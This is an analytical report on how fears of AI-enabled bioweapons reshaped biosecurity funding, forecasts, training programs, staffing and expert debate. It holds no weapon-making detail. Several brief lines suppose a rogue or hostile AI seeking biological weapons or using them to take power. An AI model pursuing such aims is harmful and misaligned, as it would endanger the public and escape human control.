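Designing a virus also doesn't remove the practical obstacles to producing it. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a deadly virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping.

So far, using these tools well has taken a lot of expertise. RAND has warned that this may change if LLM agents learn to operate them for people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, takes the same view in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), but calls the areas of concern preliminary. There is even less evidence that an AI agent might seek biological weapons itself, a possibility included in Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for proposals. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI,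 Pt. 1* found no public evidence that any agent had independently started such a project.

### What forecasters expected

Experiments can't directly measure the chance of a catastrophe, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate it. Its 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

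The experts also thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. Their median risk estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus, but 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against manipulation and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. DNA screening is an old biosecurity project, so this result supports older work as well as the new safeguards on AI models.

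Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already matched them by April 2025. Read literally, the survey then implied that the experts should raise their estimate of the risk fivefold. Moulange seems to have read it this way, because he recalled the survey as putting the risk at 1% to 2%.

A later survey suggests that most specialists made no such jump. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the same year, 2028. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, although o3 had passed the test by then and the definition now also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys may have had different respondents, so the results don't show that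 anyone contradicted their earlier answer. Some may not have known about the test result, since Moulange often meets security experts who have never heard of it. Others may have found it less alarming once it had happened. In either case, experts' answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide to what they will believe later.

Parry and colleagues also asked the group to predict the results of the laboratory trial before seeing them. The median forecast was that 27% of beginners with LLMs would finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists overestimated the most, at 40%, and superforecasters the least, at 16%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They still expected progress, though slow, and forecast that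 11% of beginners would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2030.

### The order of events

| Date | Evidence | Biosecurity programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | RAND tests LLMs from that summer | SecureBio expands its team to study LLM misuse; Johns Hopkins begins publishing on AI |
| January 2024 | RAND and OpenAI find no significant benefit | |
| 2024 | Los Alamos National Laboratory begins testing GPT-4o on laboratory tasks | NTI sets up its AI forum; Johns Hopkins's AI output peaks |
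| April 2025 | o3 matches top virologists on a written test | |
| September 2025 | Researchers announce working AI-designed bacteriophages | |
| February 2026 | Beginners gain a lot on computer tasks, but not significantly in the laboratory | |
| Spring 2026 | | Coefficient Giving asks for tests of whether AI helps experts |

The null results of January 2024 did not slow the programs down. Later that year, while the Los Alamos tests were still under way, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) argued for safeguards. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins center, was a coauthor. The argument was based on what future models might do, so an experiment on the models of 2023 could not refute it.

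The early programs also produced much of the evidence that people now cite in their favor. SecureBio wrote the virology test, took part in Zhang's study, helped compare o3 with the virologists and analyzed the transcripts from the laboratory trial. Several of the most important findings therefore have SecureBio as an author and Coefficient Giving as a funder. However, SecureBio has also drawn attention to how often the LLMs misled beginners.

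In 2023, funders had to guess how quickly AI models would improve. The models got better at answering written virology questions at least five years sooner than most surveyed experts expected. In a 2025 laboratory trial, they gave beginners little help, but the models tested are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer ones.

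## What happened to biosecurity staff and training

The experiments on AI and biological threats took up the time of virologists and biosecurity specialists, who were already scarce. It is hard to tell whether this left fewer people to work on respirators, pathogen detection and treaties, because there is much less public information about jobs than about grants.

### Signs of standalone expertise

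Standalone biosecurity expertise consists of posts, teams, training programs and career paths that would exist without AI. A post is standalone if an employer would still have a reason to fill it even if AI could not help anyone make a weapon. Gregory Lewis held such a post at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he was working on global catastrophic biological risks when he wrote his 2020 guide for 80,000 Hours. Richard Moulange's post as AI–Biosecurity Policy Manager at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is not standalone. SecureBio has a standalone team that looks for new pathogens, as well as a team that tests AI models and would have nothing to do without AI. A career path is standalone if someone can get a first job, win promotion and eventually run a team without having to take up AI.

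People are harder to classify than posts. A virologist who starts writing test questions for chatbots still knows about viruses and could return to her old work, but her old post may stay empty in the meantime. The funder's motive doesn't affect the classification, so an engineer who designs respirators has a standalone job even if the donor funds the work out of fear of AI.

There are two main hypotheses about how AI affected this workforce. AI may have drawn specialists away from their posts and attracted newcomers who would otherwise have chosen biosecurity. Or it may have brought in people and money that biology would never have had. AI-related jobs would grow in both cases, so counting them can't show which hypothesis is right. Standalone biosecurity posts should shrink or go unfilled if AI drew people away from the field, and hold steady or grow if it didn't.

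### A shortage older than ChatGPT

Biosecurity was already short of people before chatbots could have drawn any of them to AI work. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimated that 18% of the most engaged effective altruists worked on AI and 4% on biosecurity. These figures come from a 2019 survey, before both COVID-19 and ChatGPT, and the 2020 survey did not include the question. The article's headcounts are too high because it used the number of people in the top two levels of engagement as the number in the top level alone, but this error doesn't affect the percentages.

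The same article put annual funding in 2019 at $41 million for biosecurity and $40 million for AI risk, so money was not the obstacle. Biosecurity had about four and a half times as much money per engaged effective altruist, though part of that gap is probably an artifact of counting effective altruists by survey. Much of the biosecurity money went to institutions such as Johns Hopkins, where many of the staff would have had no reason to fill in the survey.

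In 2020, leaders of the movement did not see a large shortage in biosecurity. At a meeting that year, they thought AI should get 28% of the movement's money and labor and biosecurity should get 9%. 80,000 Hours guessed that AI was getting 13% and biosecurity 8%. A high proportion of the people at the meeting worked for longtermist organizations, which may have influenced the answers. Still, these leaders had wanted some of the later shift of people into AI.

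In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, Todd (2024) summarized more than 25 conversations from around February 2024, mostly with senior managers and researchers. He reported that AI safety had grown partly because existing organizations reassigned their efforts and partly because new people had entered. His example of reassignment was Rethink Priorities, a general research organization that started an AI policy think tank, so it isn't an example of biosecurity losing staff.

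Interest in biosecurity among effective altruists also remained high. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan reports that 62% of respondents to a 2024 survey rated biosecurity a top or near-top priority, compared with about 70% for AI risks. That gap is far smaller than the one in the 2019 job figures, but rating a problem as important takes much less commitment than changing careers.

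### Advice to leave AI for biology

By late 2025, people at the main funder were instead recruiting from AI safety into biosecurity. On October 2, Ajeya Cotra suggested in *Ajeya's Quick takes* that a number of generalists working on AI safety and policy (people good at operations, analysis, writing and getting things done) should probably switch to biosecurity. Cotra was a colleague of Snyder-Beattie, but she said biology was not her field.

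Cotra put the existential risk from AI at about 20% to 30% and the risk from biology at about 1% to 3%, relying largely on Snyder-Beattie for the biological figure. When asked, she guessed that that estimate included people using AI to invent worse weapons, but not a hostile AI using biological weapons to take power. This matters for recruitment because, if AI makes human attackers more dangerous, the increase counts as biological risk and strengthens the case for working on biology.

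She argued that biosecurity was much more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work to do, such as stockpiling protective equipment and developing ways to sterilize air. She thought the switch would especially suit mechanical engineers, materials scientists and physicists, as well as people who doubted that their AI policy work was achieving anything.

Headcounts alone only weakly support her advice. By one estimate, about 400 people worked on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. A member of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team counted roughly 160 people in 2026 whose full-time job was reducing existential risk from biology. That is about seven people in AI safety for each one in biosecurity. By Cotra's figures, AI is between 7 and 30 times as risky as biology, so biosecurity already had at least its proportional share of people. Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk, about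 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, would instead imply a ratio of about three to one, and biosecurity would look badly understaffed.

Splitting staff between the fields in proportion to risk makes sense if doubling either field's staff would remove the same fraction of its risk. Cotra evidently expects doubling to achieve more in biology, where she thinks practical projects could "take a big bite out of the problem". Her case depends much more on those projects working than on how few people the field has.

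Both counts are also rough. The AI estimate covers staff at AI safety organizations and probably misses many academics. The biosecurity count leaves out anyone whose job is only partly biosecurity, and it doesn't show how many of the 160 work on AI. Another guess from within the field is that fewer than 30 people work on defenses for use after prevention fails. Snyder-Beattie's 2025 figure of fewer than 100 described a narrower group than the 160, so the difference doesn't show growth.

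None of these figures measures biosecurity as a whole. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* notes that relatively few people in the broader field work specifically on catastrophic or engineered pandemics. The count of 160 people is smaller than the number of alumni from a single Johns Hopkins fellowship.

### The funder's call for biosecurity training

In early 2026, Abbey, a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, published an informal call for more biosecurity field-building (recruiting, training and connecting people). Abbey credited field-building programs with much of the progress in AI safety and thought biosecurity was now probably neglected by comparison. A handful of AIxBio programs existed, but few programs were devoted to biosecurity alone, and there was little training on the four pillars (protective equipment, hardened buildings, detection and medical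 countermeasures).

The post names the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub in England as the only exclusively biosecurity program Abbey knew of. Abbey apparently added it only after a commenter pointed it out and said that Coefficient Giving's own biosecurity team was probably funding it. Abbey admitted the mistake. Someone from the Hub then confirmed that it had helped start an AIxBio stream at one fellowship and a biosecurity stream at another, so even this program was already putting part of its effort into AI.

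Abbey suggested that organizations add talks, workshops and research mentoring on biology, especially in places with more biologists and engineers than programmers, such as Berlin and Brussels. Because the defenses have little potential for misuse, Abbey wanted to encourage work on them broadly.

The call was a response to AI, which Abbey expected to make it much easier for a bad actor, including a rogue AI system, to engineer a dangerous pathogen. But the recruits would mostly learn about masks, buildings and detection. If the call succeeds, fear of AI will have produced standalone biosecurity expertise, as the more favorable hypothesis predicts. These jobs would also be at risk if the funder's view of AI changed.

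### Why so few people entered

Only some explanations for the shortage involve AI. Secrecy and a lack of entry-level programs would keep people out of biosecurity even if AI did not exist, while better pay and the excitement of a fast-moving technology could draw them to AI instead.

Biosecurity specialists are careful not to say things that could help attackers, which makes it hard for them to explain the danger to recruits. When Cotra published her advice, the critic David Thorstad replied that there was little evidence of existential risk from biology and that he had struggled to get anyone to tell him what they were worried about. Another commenter gave mirror bacteria as a concrete example. Specialists can discuss mirror bacteria fairly openly, which may be partly why the topic has become so prominent in recruitment.

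Secrecy is especially hard on beginners, who can't easily judge how serious the danger is or prove their competence by publishing sensitive work. Around 2023, junior researchers complained that they had to defer to a few senior people, especially at Open Philanthropy, whose staff had little time to explain their reasoning. Some newcomers settled on a short list of projects that seemed safe to discuss, mainly protective equipment and ultraviolet light. One person working on far-UVC acknowledged choosing it over possibly more valuable projects partly because it seemed safe to discuss. AI alignment researchers, meanwhile, argued about their subject on public forums that any student could read.

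This secrecy long predates ChatGPT, so it can explain why biosecurity was small but not why people would start to leave. It may have mattered more after 2022, when people newly worried about catastrophes could choose a less secretive field instead. AI has since weakened the case for secrecy. At least one member of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team now thinks the field was too cautious, partly because freely available models may eventually lead attackers to the most dangerous information anyway.

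The evidence about pay and status is mostly anecdotal. Some people who urge others to move to biology believe that AI work offers more money, prestige and career opportunities, and one admitted that these had affected their own choices. That is plausible, but showing how much they matter would require comparing job offers made to similar people. Many AI safety jobs require machine learning skills that a typical biologist doesn't have, so the two fields probably compete most for generalists.

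The lack of entry routes has the clearest support. Snyder-Beattie and Alley were already inviting people to sign up for large biosecurity projects in January 2022, but there were few places where someone could try the work for a few months. Training is slow to expand because the people who could mentor newcomers are also doing the work itself.

### New fellowships and courses

The Cambridge Biosecurity Hub shows how AI entered the training. BlueDot Impact's *Cambridge Biosecurity Hub*, an early plan for the group, gives its goal as reducing global catastrophic biological risks by drawing talented people into biosecurity. Grace Braithwaite, a former doctor in Britain's National Health Service, and Sandy Hickson, a doctoral student in genetics, founded the Hub in November 2023. They ran it part-time for two years, with a reading group, a talk series and, in 2024, a one-day biosecurity symposium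 for about 100 people.

Braithwaite became the Hub's first full-time employee in November 2025, with Coefficient Giving's agreement. The largest event of her first six months was again a symposium, this time on AI and biology. More than 90 people attended, about as many as before. It was timed to suit a fellowship on the same subject, whose fellows presented posters there.

That fellowship is the clearest example of training that depends on AI. ERA, a Cambridge organization that had run AI fellowships for about five years, held it with the Hub from January to March 2026. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* lists four possible research directions: tests for AI models, governance of potentially harmful AI tools, mapping of AI-driven threats, and AI-assisted defenses such as early warning and contact tracing. A summer round followed the same model. ERA paid £5,250 for eight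 weeks in the winter. EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* advertises summer pay equivalent to £34,125 a year, which is the same rate.

Braithwaite says that about half of the winter fellows now have jobs in biosecurity. She doesn't say how many of the jobs are about AI, or how many of the fellows would have found such jobs without the fellowship. She describes the group as very impressive, so some of them probably had good prospects already.

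Other AI safety programs also added biology. MATS's *Sentinel Bio* describes a stream in its AI safety research program in which Toby Webster, a program director at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, supervises work on securing biological data and biological AI models. One of the stream's priorities is strategy for a world with "biological superintelligence". A biosecurity specialist is therefore training people for AI-specific work, though half an hour of individual meetings a week takes little time from his other work.

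The "AIxBio" label can also cover older concerns. BlueDot Impact's *AI x Bio Hackathon* is open to people with no biosecurity experience. Its organizers justify the event partly by the lack of mandatory screening for benchtop DNA synthesizers, which would be a weakness even without AI. They also want AI to process data from pathogen surveillance, a long-standing public health task.

Pivotal, another organization known for AI safety fellowships, moved further from AI with its first Frontier Biodefense Fellowship, planned for August to October 2026. It planned to take at least 20 fellows, with stipends of £6,000 to £8,000 for nine weeks. AIxBio is only one of the eight project areas that Pivotal (2026) lists, which also include protective equipment, detection, biohardening and mirror life. Applicants did not need a background in biology.

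Pivotal's fellowship is some of the best evidence that AI brought resources into biosecurity. Pivotal is reusing a training model it developed for AI safety, and the fellows were to work at the London Initiative for Safe AI. But the fellowship needed 17 mentors, equal to about a tenth of the 160 people in the full-time count, so it can't expand quickly unless some fellows stay and become mentors.

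Renaissance Philanthropy has tried to recruit people who are already senior. Its *Big if True Science Accelerator (BiTS)* invites research leaders from other fields to work on protection against engineered pathogens. It also invites biosecurity specialists who are thinking of raising their ambitions in "the new funding environment". Growth in grants seems to be creating roles, or at least the expectation of them.

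### Training that did not need AI

Older programs continued alongside the new ones. The Center for Health Security's *Center Announces Fellows Accepted to 2026 ELBI Class* reports that the Johns Hopkins fellowship for emerging biosecurity leaders is in its thirteenth year and has more than 330 alumni. Its new fellows include people from RAND, the European Commission and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The program is part-time and its fellows mostly have careers already, so it strengthens the field without necessarily adding full-time staff.

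The United Nations disarmament office has trained more than 140 young scientists since 2019, according to Opportunities for Africans. Its 2026 program offered 20 places to scientists from the Global South and included a visit to Geneva during talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention.

Universities also started standalone programs after ChatGPT's release. Brown Pandemic Center's *Biosecurity Game Changers Fellows Announcement* (2024) introduced eight fellows who would work with partners such as the vaccine coalition CEPI and the convention's support unit. The center has since developed training for African specialists, and its *Fellowship Announcement* describes work on complying with the convention and reducing deliberate and accidental threats. In March 2026, fundsforNGOs' *Pandemic Center Secures $900K Grant for African Biosecurity* (2026) reported that the Carnegie Corporation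 of New York, a foundation outside the effective altruist network, would fund a three-year program at the center for mid-career professionals.

The Council on Strategic Risks offered a biodefense bootcamp in 2026 to people from national security, global health and international relations. An effective altruist opportunities board listed it as *Fellowship, Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp (2026)* and tagged "AI governance understanding" as a relevant skill. A count of AI programs based on the board's tags would include the bootcamp, although its title and intended participants suggest a focus on general biodefense.

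These examples are incomplete, but they show that Abbey's description fits some parts of the field better than others. Short, full-time programs that prepared newcomers for work on extreme biological risks were rare and often had an AI theme. Training for people already in government, public health or diplomacy existed before the AI programs and kept growing.

### Departures and job advertisements

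Individual departures are not always evidence of a wider loss of staff. Seth Donoughe announced in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that he was stepping down as head of SecureBio's AI group because "complementary work needs doing". Jasper Götting, who had led the group's AI research since 2024, replaced him. The post was already specific to AI, so Donoughe's departure is not evidence of whether SecureBio's pathogen detection team was losing people.

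AI companies compete for some weapons expertise. *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (Konrad, 2026) described job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's asked for a doctorate in chemistry, chemical engineering or a similar subject, and expertise in explosives or chemical weapons. The jobs were not in biology, and the advertisements don't show whether the people hired came from public health agencies, universities or other AI companies.

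The Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, had supported at least one standalone post, Lewis's, but its hiring freeze began before ChatGPT came out. Braithwaite, by contrast, left medicine for a full-time biosecurity job after ChatGPT's release.

Annual staff lists from the same organizations, starting in 2021 or earlier, would distinguish between the hypotheses much better than any of these cases. Someone could sort every post by whether it would exist without AI, then track where the people who left went. If AI took staff away from the field, former pathogen and treaty specialists should turn up in AI jobs while their old posts disappear or stay vacant. If AI added to the field, the number of posts that would exist without AI should hold steady or increase, and many of the new staff should come from outside biosecurity.

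Employers could add the number of qualified applicants for each job and how long it took to fill. Salary offers would show whether candidates turned down biosecurity for better-paid AI work. To study newcomers, the fellowships could follow both the people they accepted and those they narrowly rejected, and ask everyone at the start what they would do without a place. The answers would distinguish applicants who would otherwise have worked on vaccines from those who would have gone into software.

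## How biosecurity practitioners judged the change

Staff lists could show where biosecurity specialists went, but not whether they approved of the change. In 2019, about three years before ChatGPT came out, some were already uneasy about the main funder's influence, though the argument then was over extreme pandemics, not AI.

### The 2019 dispute

Filippa Lentzos, who studies biosecurity at King's College London, criticized Open Philanthropy in an article that year. She argued that its money was absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity and focusing it on global catastrophes, a "narrow, extremely unlikely, aspect of biosecurity risk". She also worried that heavy investment in one area could permanently change the field's thinking, and that Open Philanthropy had become powerful faster than scholars could examine its effects.

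Effective altruists discussed the article online. The person who started the discussion had spoken privately with biosecurity researchers and reported that they were excited to have a major new funder but wary of the sudden change in which work was easiest to get funded. Some established researchers had switched to global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs). The researchers seemed to consider these risks a valid concern, but not important enough to overwhelm other work.

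This is a second-hand summary of conversations with an unknown number of people, and its author left out details so that researchers could keep speaking freely. It does describe a plausible way for a funder to redirect a field without pressuring anyone, in which researchers who would rather study laboratory accidents apply for GCBR grants because those are the grants available.

A philanthropic adviser who admitted to being biased replied that Open Philanthropy's reasoning was more rigorous than that of almost all its peers, and that Lentzos was treating funding as zero-sum. The adviser also saw a tension in describing the researchers as both highly intelligent and easily swayed by a rich donor. The adviser suggested that if they had changed direction after hearing the funder's arguments, perhaps the arguments were good, and added that other funders would steer research too.

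The zero-sum reply doesn't address the part of Lentzos's complaint that was about people. New grants don't have to reduce anyone else's, but an experienced researcher who takes up extreme risks has less time for ordinary ones. The point about intelligence is also weak, because a clever researcher still has to pay salaries, and accepting a grant doesn't show that the funder's arguments persuaded anyone.

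Accountability was another point of disagreement. Open Philanthropy was gaining influence over international policy without answering to governments, and the person who started the discussion asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention should accept philanthropic money at all. The adviser replied that governments mostly serve their own citizens and think roughly four years ahead, and that future generations can't vote. Those are reasons to want a funder like Open Philanthropy, but they leave open who would correct the funder if it misjudged the threat.

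Much of the dispute was about how likely a catastrophe is. In earlier articles, Lentzos had argued that synthetic biology is harder than it looks, that terrorists have little interest in biological weapons of mass destruction, and that talk of bioterrorism could distract from the danger from states. Anyone who accepts these arguments will see GCBR funding as a distraction, however carefully the funder behaves, while people who think even a small chance of extinction outweighs ordinary outbreaks will see it as overdue.

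### What would count as capture

Capture means that an outside funder or cause sets a field's agenda against the judgment of its practitioners, while reinforcement means that an outside cause brings money, attention and people to priorities the practitioners already held.

If AI captured biosecurity, we would expect practitioners to report taking up AI topics that they considered less important. We would also expect people who doubted the threat to have trouble getting grants or to speak only anonymously, and work on respirators, pathogen detection and treaties to lose money or staff. If AI reinforced biosecurity, we would expect practitioners to say that it gave them new reasons to do what they already wanted to do. We would also expect skeptics to be able to publish with the funder's money, and the older work to hold steady or grow.

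These tests can give different results for different people. Agreement with the funder is also ambiguous, because the funder may have chosen grantees who already shared its views rather than changed anyone's mind. And the comparison has to start from the field as it stood in 2022, after several years of GCBR funding, because a researcher who moved to engineered pandemics in 2018 was not responding to chatbots.

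### Signed criticism

Signed arguments are the easiest testimony to check, since readers can follow the reasoning and look for conflicts of interest. But these arguments probably understate discontent with funders, because people have a reason not to publicly criticize a funder they depend on.

Soon after the White House's October 2023 executive order on AI, CSET warned that "focusing attention solely on AI may detract from existing, foundational biosecurity gaps". It argued that even non-experts can already cause biological harm without AI. It wanted safeguards at every stage, including better monitoring of some physical materials and more biosecurity training for researchers. It also pointed out that US policies on risky research did not clearly define which experiments they covered. Because an AI-designed pathogen does no harm until somebody makes it, a clearer policy would help against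 pathogens designed by people or AI.

CSET objected to focusing on AI alone. It praised the executive order for requiring DNA synthesis screening in federally funded research, a longstanding biosecurity goal that an AI policy had advanced. Its position is therefore compatible with the view that attention to AI can reinforce older biosecurity work, as long as the older gaps also get attention.

Five years after her article on Open Philanthropy, Lentzos returned to the subject with Littlewood and colleagues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2024). They welcomed the new initiatives and funding but warned that debates about AI "risk an overly narrow threat focus". They called the anticipated risk hypothetical. They argued that much of what a chatbot could tell an attacker was already online, and that biological weapons programs had always needed long trial and error because living organisms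 behave unpredictably. More states and terrorist groups would have succeeded, they argued, if the work were easy.

They also described how the subject had come to governments' attention. In 2023, *Science* reported on a classroom exercise at MIT in which students asked chatbots how to obtain a dangerous virus. More reports followed, and by that November the British prime minister was warning about AI and biological weapons. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) similarly links policy attention to a flurry of media reports, often featuring the heads of think tanks and AI companies. These accounts suggest that journalists and industry helped set the agenda, so accusing only a philanthropic funder of capture would be incomplete.

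Al Mauroni, an American specialist on chemical and biological weapons policy, granted in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* that an AI model without safeguards could help with some steps in making a biological weapon. But he thought that acquiring the right strain and dispersing it would remain big obstacles, and that an angry loner would be more likely to buy a rifle than to attempt such an attack. He asked which existing terrorist groups wanted biological weapons, and why states with established programs would need AI to design new ones. He would rather spend money on laboratory biosecurity and gathering intelligence about likely attackers.

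His question about intent is a good one, and tests of AI models can't answer it. On capability, he relied heavily on Milton Leitenberg's 2005 assessment of bioterrorism and did not discuss the controlled trials. By the time he wrote in 2026, those trials offered some support for his skepticism about novices but also some reason to worry about experts.

Mauroni also quoted a narrower criticism by Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson of Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience. They were glad that AI companies were testing for pandemic risks but thought the companies focused too much on a lone terrorist with a virus. They wanted more attention to states and organized groups, and separate tests for chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread between people. Their proposals would expand work on AI threats. Hersman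 and Nelson are also the kind of specialists who would supposedly have been silenced if the field had been captured.

### An argument against combining the threats

Junaid Nabi, a physician and senior fellow at the Aspen Institute, also complained about misplaced attention, but he wanted more focus on AI-enabled weapons. In *Biodefense Blind Spot* (2026), published in the national security publication *War on the Rocks*, he argued that the United States confuses preparing for natural pandemics with defending against deliberate attacks. He thought a combined strategy had made sense while natural pathogens and those used in attacks faced similar evolutionary limits, but that AI-assisted design had removed that justification.

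One of his examples was pathogen surveillance. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention looks for variants of known pathogens in patient samples, and Nabi argued that this method could miss a designed sequence unlike any known organism's. He wanted the government to monitor DNA orders and equipment purchases as well, and he thought pandemic spending crowded out this kind of work. By his figures, the government allocated about $20 billion to pandemic preparedness in fiscal year 2024, while the center that tests AI models for biological risks faced a proposed cut of 35%.

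The budget comparison is less persuasive than the point about surveillance. Nabi cites a Johns Hopkins recommendation of at least $8 million to $10 million a year for federal AI safety work. The higher amount is 0.05% of $20 billion, so the government could pay for it without noticeably reducing pandemic preparedness funding. But if officials accepted that pandemic programs undermine biodefense, they would have a reason to move much larger sums. Of the people making these arguments, Nabi comes closest to asking for what critics of the AI framing fear.

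Mauroni had read Nabi's article and asked how much the government should spend on a remote technical possibility when a natural pandemic was much more likely. He agreed with Nabi that the word "biodefense" covers too many things, but he opposed Nabi's plan to consolidate the work of different agencies. Both men wanted to separate deliberate threats from natural ones but drew opposite conclusions about AI.

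### What laboratory specialists told an interviewer

Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. She begins *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* by asking why biological attacks are so rare. She concluded from the interviews that biological weapons are hard to make and work poorly as weapons. Attackers can't aim or time a virus, and they can't easily protect their own side without revealing their plans.

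Although AI could help an attacker with some of the reading, design and planning, Olvera points out that it also helps with bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, so it doesn't make biological weapons more attractive relative to the alternatives. This argument holds for attackers with ordinary political or military goals, but it is weaker for someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, because a bomb is a poor substitute for that purpose. She acknowledges that new kinds of attackers could appear and that automated laboratories could reduce the skill required.

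She also thinks public alarm differs from what practitioners told her because the people who understand the risk best mostly work in laboratories, government agencies or national security and don't write about it publicly. Advocacy and policy organizations do, and she thinks their incentives push them toward worst cases. In her account, AI researchers ask how AI could help to build a weapon, while practitioners ask what most limits an attacker. The two communities' different ways of assessing risk had also been a topic at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 roundtable.

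Interviewers can ask follow-up questions that the writer of a signed essay doesn't have to answer, but they also choose whom to interview and what to print. Olvera doesn't say how many people she spoke to or how many disagreed with her conclusion. Her claim about incentives could also apply to laboratory scientists, who have reasons to play down a risk that might bring them more regulation.

Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience gave nearly the opposite assessment in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He argued that nature does not set the upper limit on how dangerous a pathogen can be, since engineers routinely make materials stronger than anything in nature. He worried that AI could help even a state as capable as Russia build something worse than anyone has seen. His job depends on this threat, but his machine learning background makes him better qualified than most critics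 to judge the design tools.

### The case for reinforcement

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains its work on AI in terms that biosecurity specialists would have recognized before ChatGPT. At a minimum, it wants governments to address the danger that AI might make it much easier to bring back viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, or to create new pathogens that could cause pandemics in people, animals or plants. The center describes the serious risks as a narrow subset of what AI could do in biology, and it wants to protect the benefits, including faster detection of outbreaks.

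Specialists had worried about both dangers long before 2023 and had proposed many of the same safeguards, including synthesis screening. For organizations such as the Johns Hopkins center and NTI, AI mainly strengthens the argument for measures they already supported.

Some of the support is for safeguards against risks from AI. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers, including some from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford, Columbia and New York University, endorsed a framework for protecting certain biological data much as hospitals protect sensitive health records. They wanted to keep infectious disease data off the open web if it could help AI design deadly viruses.

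The number of signatures shows that the idea has support beyond one small organization, but not how common the view is, because only people who agree sign a public endorsement. One of the anonymous experts 80,000 Hours interviewed called controls on data a tough question, with strong feelings "on many sides".

### Twelve anonymous specialists

In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, 12 biosecurity experts discuss whether AI has changed what they work on. They include government policymakers, foundation grantmakers and researchers, all at least mid-career, and some identify as effective altruists. The interviews took place about a year before publication, and one expert referred to Britain's AI safety summit of November 2023, so the interviews predate most of the experiments on AI and biological threats.

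Three of the 12 practitioners clearly said that AI had changed their priorities. One had moved to AI and biology because the risk was urgent and governments were willing to act. Another was less worried about chatbots than many people were but thought AI in biology had created new risks. The third called ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" but had begun to favor AI-based DNA screening, because they expected design tools to soon produce dangerous sequences that current checks could not recognize.

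Two others said they had mostly kept to their earlier work, and one of them wanted the field to "keep doing what we are doing but with renewed urgency". The remaining seven discussed the threat without clearly saying whether their own priorities had changed.

Several also wanted safeguards that predate the chatbots. Five of the 12 experts named controls on synthetic DNA or other biological materials, or on the step from a digital design to a physical virus. The expert who had moved to AI thought DNA screening might be more effective than regulating AI. The expert with new worries about AI in biology proposed adding to public health surveillance so that it could recognize engineered pathogens. Nabi had noticed the same gap and concluded that natural and deliberate threats need separate systems.

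Some experts were also critical. One had heard for 20 years that each new technology would let anyone become a bioterrorist, and found the current discussion "a little too alarmist". Another knew several people who had left biosecurity for AI in the previous year, and thought the loss might be a mistake if it lasted. But the same expert thought that more of those who remained should switch to work on AI and biology.

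None of the 12 experts said that a funder had made them change direction. This is some evidence against capture by funders, because the experts were anonymous and could have said so freely. But they were asked about AI, not funders, so they may not have thought to mention it. 80,000 Hours also chose experts it considered trustworthy, and it belongs to the same effective altruist network as Open Philanthropy. Because the answers are anonymous, readers can't see who pays each expert or other details they would need to judge each answer.

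### Who paid the skeptics

With Open Philanthropy's support, Michael Montague wrote one of the most thorough arguments against the AI threat. He was then a senior scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a research analyst at the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), he argued that nobody can work out from a new organism's design how it will spread in the real world, because that depends mostly on its surroundings, and people have too little data about them. More computing power or a smarter AI would not supply the missing data.

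He concluded that only a well-funded program set up to do harm could produce a global catastrophe this way, not lone attackers or careless scientists. He therefore thought controls such as DNA screening would achieve little, because any group with enough resources could get around them. He wanted governments to rely on intelligence agencies, which could look for such large programs.

The argument is strongest for truly new organisms. Montague thought that health authorities could probably contain a known virus such as smallpox if it returned, because doctors already have vaccines and know how it spreads. But his center's AI page lists the return of extinct viruses among the dangers that governments most need to address. Not all Johns Hopkins staff agreed with the funder, or with each other, about the threat.

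Montague's paper became evidence in a dispute over whether Open Philanthropy's money had biased research. An online critic had accused the funder of paying for weak science to support restrictions on freely downloadable AI models. Someone replied that it had also paid for Montague's work, which the critic had not mentioned. The paper does refute the claim that Open Philanthropy paid only for research that supported its fears about AI.

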